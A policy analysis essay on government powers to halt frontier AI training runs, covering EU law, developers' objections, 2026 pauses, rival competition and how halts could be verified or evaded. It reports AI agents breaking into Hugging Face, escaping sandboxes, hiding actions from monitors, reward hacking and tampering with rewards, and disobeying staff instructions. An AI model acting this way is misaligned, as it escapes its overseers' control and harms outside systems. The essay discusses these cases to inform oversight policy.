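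EU measures must also be proportionate. The Commission would have to show that a halt was suitable for reducing the danger, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefits justified the burden on the company. On day 30, the company could offer to take the coding tool away from its 200 engineers and repeat the test within three days. A halt of several months would be hard to defend unless the Commission could explain why this offer was not enough.

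The company could go to the EU's General Court as soon as the Commission adopted a binding decision, without waiting for a final order as it might have to under the FRONTIER Act. Filing the case would not automatically suspend the halt. To restart the run before judgment, the company would have to show that it had a reasonable case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweighed the public's.

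The company would have a reasonable case, since the AI Act does not expressly let the Commission stop training. Proving irreparable harm would be harder. EU judges usually assume that compensation can repair a financial loss, unless the loss threatens the company's survival. A large developer with other income would therefore probably have to keep the training run paused while the court decided.

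## Developers' objections to being stopped midway

By early December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted AI development to slow down. But a company can support an industry-wide slowdown and still oppose a legal power to stop its own training run while competitors continue theirs. Developers and their allies have practical objections to that power that a fair hearing would not resolve.

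### Slowing the industry and stopping one company

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI safety experts signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they wanted countries to coordinate the speed of AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies had also signed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says only that some of the company's senior leaders and many of its employees did.

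Supporting the letter did not commit anyone to obey a halt order. Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by its chief executive and published in September, proposed outside evaluators in every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

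*Beyond our control*, in The Business Times, reports that by 30 November Dario Amodei had accepted a government power to halt development temporarily. That power could stop one of Anthropic's own runs. He still opposes a general pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who broadly supports stricter rules, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone took part. His answer would show how much of his opposition depends on competition.

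OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But neither that statement nor Altman and Brockman's later call for limits on superintelligence makes it clear that OpenAI accepts that an official could keep a run stopped.

Meta has been more doubtful about slowing down at all. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and vowed never to "stifle" AI. But his administration had restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, so a company cannot assume from these statements that he will never restrict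 AI.

### Wasted computing power and lost time

A developer that has to stop midway may keep paying for idle chips and miss a release date it promised to customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily accepted some of these consequences in 2026.

The table lists the main pauses that the two companies imposed on training and related work between July and September.

| Company | What stopped | How it resumed |
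|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with possible internet access | In a limited form fairly quickly, then one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, on a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On 28 August |
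| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | After several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | On 1 October, after 11 days |

Neither company stopped all its work. Forlini reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during the August pause. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first, so that the people studying the problem could resume work before everyone else. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

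The 11-day pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. An 11-day pause would cost the hypothetical company more than $11 million in idle chips, but a pause that uncovered problems like these could easily be worth the money.

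OpenAI has not published the full cost of its pauses, but it wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that investigating the Hugging Face intrusion used an estimated $4 million to $15 million of computing, which does not include the cost of stopping training. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, and this added cost continues after a pause ends. Anthropic did not publish a figure for its pause in reinforcement learning either, but *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, says it was plausibly much more expensive than the company's pause in cybersecurity tests.

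An earlier episode suggests that stopping can also save work. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding unnecessary caveats to its answers. It had learned that these would earn rewards. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before this behaviour, changed the training tasks and continued. If they had noticed the problem later, they would have had to discard more training.

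These examples are better evidence about reinforcement learning than about pre-training. Anthropic's postponement of its next model from November to January concerns pre-training, but the company had not started the run. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research continued and will recover part of the lost time. The companies also chose which work to stop. An official who ordered a whole data centre to shut down could do much more damage, which is a good reason to limit an order to the dangerous work.

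### Rivals that keep training

A halt that applies to one company gives its competitors time to catch up. Developers may take this objection most seriously, because the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic's old safety policy explicitly allowed it to weaken its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and it claims that the last one leads a ranking of coding agents. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, which is long enough for a competitor to win a lot of customers.

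A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by testing competitors too. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause some of its work whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then hear about the result and pause related work. The developers all analyse the danger and resume after taking adequate precautions. The scheme could operate through public pressure, an agreement among companies, a shared auditor or a law.

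Stopping every company because one model failed would be excessive if a fault in that company's test environment caused the failure. It would be fairer to give competitors a few days to run the same test and stop only those whose models also fail. Companies that agreed to pause together would need the government's help to avoid antitrust trouble, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

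China is a harder problem because an American regulator cannot test Chinese models or stop Chinese runs. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei says one reason not to pause is the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped for 45 days, they could lose an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

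But stopping one company would have a much smaller effect. The country's lead depends on its best model, whoever makes it. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one. As long as the second company keeps training, the national lead can shrink by at most two months, however long the leader stops. A series of halts across the industry would threaten the lead more, and officials should consider that before ordering them.

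Some halts might protect the American lead. A Chinese laboratory could gain more from stealing a checkpoint than from a six-week American delay, so it may be worth pausing a run to secure the weights. thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the government has other ways to slow China. Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls, including one to track Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad.

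### Whether officials can judge a half-trained model

A half-trained model is hard to judge because its abilities can change within days. An official who knows it less well than the engineers do might stop a harmless run, or approve a dangerous one after reading a persuasive report.

thezvi shares the second worry although he favours regulation. He asks who would decide what a risk report has to contain and whether it is good enough. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy of its own, which he takes as a sign that companies could give regulators paperwork that does not reflect how they really make decisions.

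Expertise inside a company does not prevent mistakes, however. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments but that human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's employees did not know about the message board its agents used before the Hugging Face intrusion. Outsiders have also found serious problems. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, discovered a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

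An official can justify a short halt without understanding everything about a model. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an internal rule gives staff 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. A regulator could apply the same reasoning and halt a run for a few days while the company repeats a worrying test.

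The expertise objection is much stronger against a long halt. To decide whether a company has made its model safe enough to continue, an agency needs people who can examine the model themselves or find independent experts to do it. Evaluators inside the company could help, but thezvi writes that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law that relied on these evaluators would have to guarantee that access.

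### Punishing critics and favouring friends

Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to control the regulators, and the same objection applies to any power to halt a run. A dishonest official could stop a company's run because its chief executive had criticised the president, or to help a competitor with better political connections, and could let a friend's dangerous run continue. Even if officials used the power honestly, companies would lobby over it, because a stop of a few weeks can change which company leads the industry.

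The industry has recent reasons to worry. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one judge found that the government had punished the company for its views. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes technology companies that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach and were shaken by his administration's plan to vet AI models. Some wanted a return to regulation like Biden's. Clear limits in a statute might suit them better than unpredictable pressure.

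Leaving the decision to companies would not remove self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Amodei himself thinks self-regulation is not enough. But a company can normally stop only its own run, while an official could stop any company's.

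Congress could make this power harder to abuse. The law should set out in advance which test results can lead to a halt, and an evaluator who does not work for the agency should confirm the result. The agency should then run the same test on comparable models from other developers, which would make it harder to single out one company. It should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Officials who have a financial interest in a developer or are negotiating a contract with it should take no part in the decision.

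The agency should also record its reasons when it learns of a serious danger and decides not to act. Otherwise, favouritism would be very hard to detect, because nobody challenges an order that was never made. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and written findings would help, but the bill gives the decision to one member of the president's cabinet. A president would find it harder to control a commission with members from both parties, if the courts let Congress protect the commissioners from dismissal.

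Prompt court review would probably be the best safeguard against officials using a halt to punish a developer, and testing competitors the best safeguard against favouritism. Neither would stop an official from privately threatening to halt a run. Congress could require the agency to log its contacts with developers about possible halts and give the log to its inspector general, but an official could still make a threat by telephone and leave it out of the log.

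### Waiting for release

Another argument is that a model harms people only when somebody uses it, so the law should regulate uses. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI research team, made this argument against SB 1047 in 2024. He compared AI to an electric motor, which people can put in a blender or a guided bomb. On this view, a regulator who stops a training run prevents the model's good uses as well as its bad ones, before anyone knows what they will be.

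This argument is reasonable for pre-training, as long as nobody can steal the weights or use the checkpoints. Under those conditions, waiting for more evidence does little harm, although a company may be less willing to abandon a model after it has paid for the whole run.

The argument for waiting until release does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model already takes actions during training. OpenAI accepts that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm through unauthorised actions during development, even if nobody tries to misuse it. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports. Amodei, who heads another AI company, fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over computers across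 the internet. Nobody has shown that his forecast is right, but waiting for the agents' owner to release a product would not prevent such an attack.

Training can also make a model more willing to do harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that let it earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that continuing a badly designed run can make a model behave worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the attacks were simulated and Anthropic chose flawed environments on purpose.

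Internal use can be dangerous too. IT Brief New Zealand describes an unreleased OpenAI model that kept looking for ways around restrictions when earlier models would usually have stopped. Once, staff told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions instead. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, improved its training and monitoring, and then let a limited group use it again. A regulator that could act only after release would have had no role in this. Even a law that regulates only use, as Ng preferred, should therefore cover use before release.

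### Moving the run abroad or hiding it

If one country stops a run, the developer might copy the latest checkpoint to another country and continue there. A full checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might be about 14 terabytes, which would take a little over three hours to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

Finding the chips would be much harder. To keep up the pace of the hypothetical run, the company would need nearly 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each ran at about 40% of its maximum speed. The chips would have to be in one place or linked by very fast connections. Most companies could not rent that many at short notice, and building a new data centre would take months. A large developer that already had spare chips abroad might have them ready in days.

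Export controls on the checkpoint could prevent a company from moving a halted run abroad. So could an order under the FRONTIER Act, which would also bind foreign subsidiaries. The threat to move is more serious for future runs. If the United States often stopped training for weak reasons, companies would have a strong incentive to build their next data centres abroad.

A company might instead pretend to stop and continue in secret. A cluster of that size could draw about 80 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity supplier. But power use shows only that the chips are busy, and the company could claim they were serving customers. That claim would be especially plausible for reinforcement learning, because much of the computing consists of running the model, as serving customers does. So inspectors would need access to the company's records and machines. Many employees would also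 know about the run, and any of them could report it.

Verifying a halt is harder between countries that do not trust each other. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for detecting large training runs that broke international rules. Chips would occasionally record the weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run. The system would need new chip features and cooperation from the countries that make and buy the chips. It would work less well if developers learned to train powerful models on many small, scattered clusters.

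The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has drafted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, since better methods could let a developer do more with less computing power.

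These limits are far stricter than a power to stop one dangerous run. The hypothetical run would pass 10^24 operations after 12 hours, long before its worrying test result on day 30. MIRI's researchers accept that their plan would give up some of the benefits of AI and America's technological lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and the system could give authoritarian governments new opportunities to abuse power. The researchers would accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence even more dangerous.

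No government has adopted the plan. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking, but a warning sent through that channel would not require anyone to stop training.
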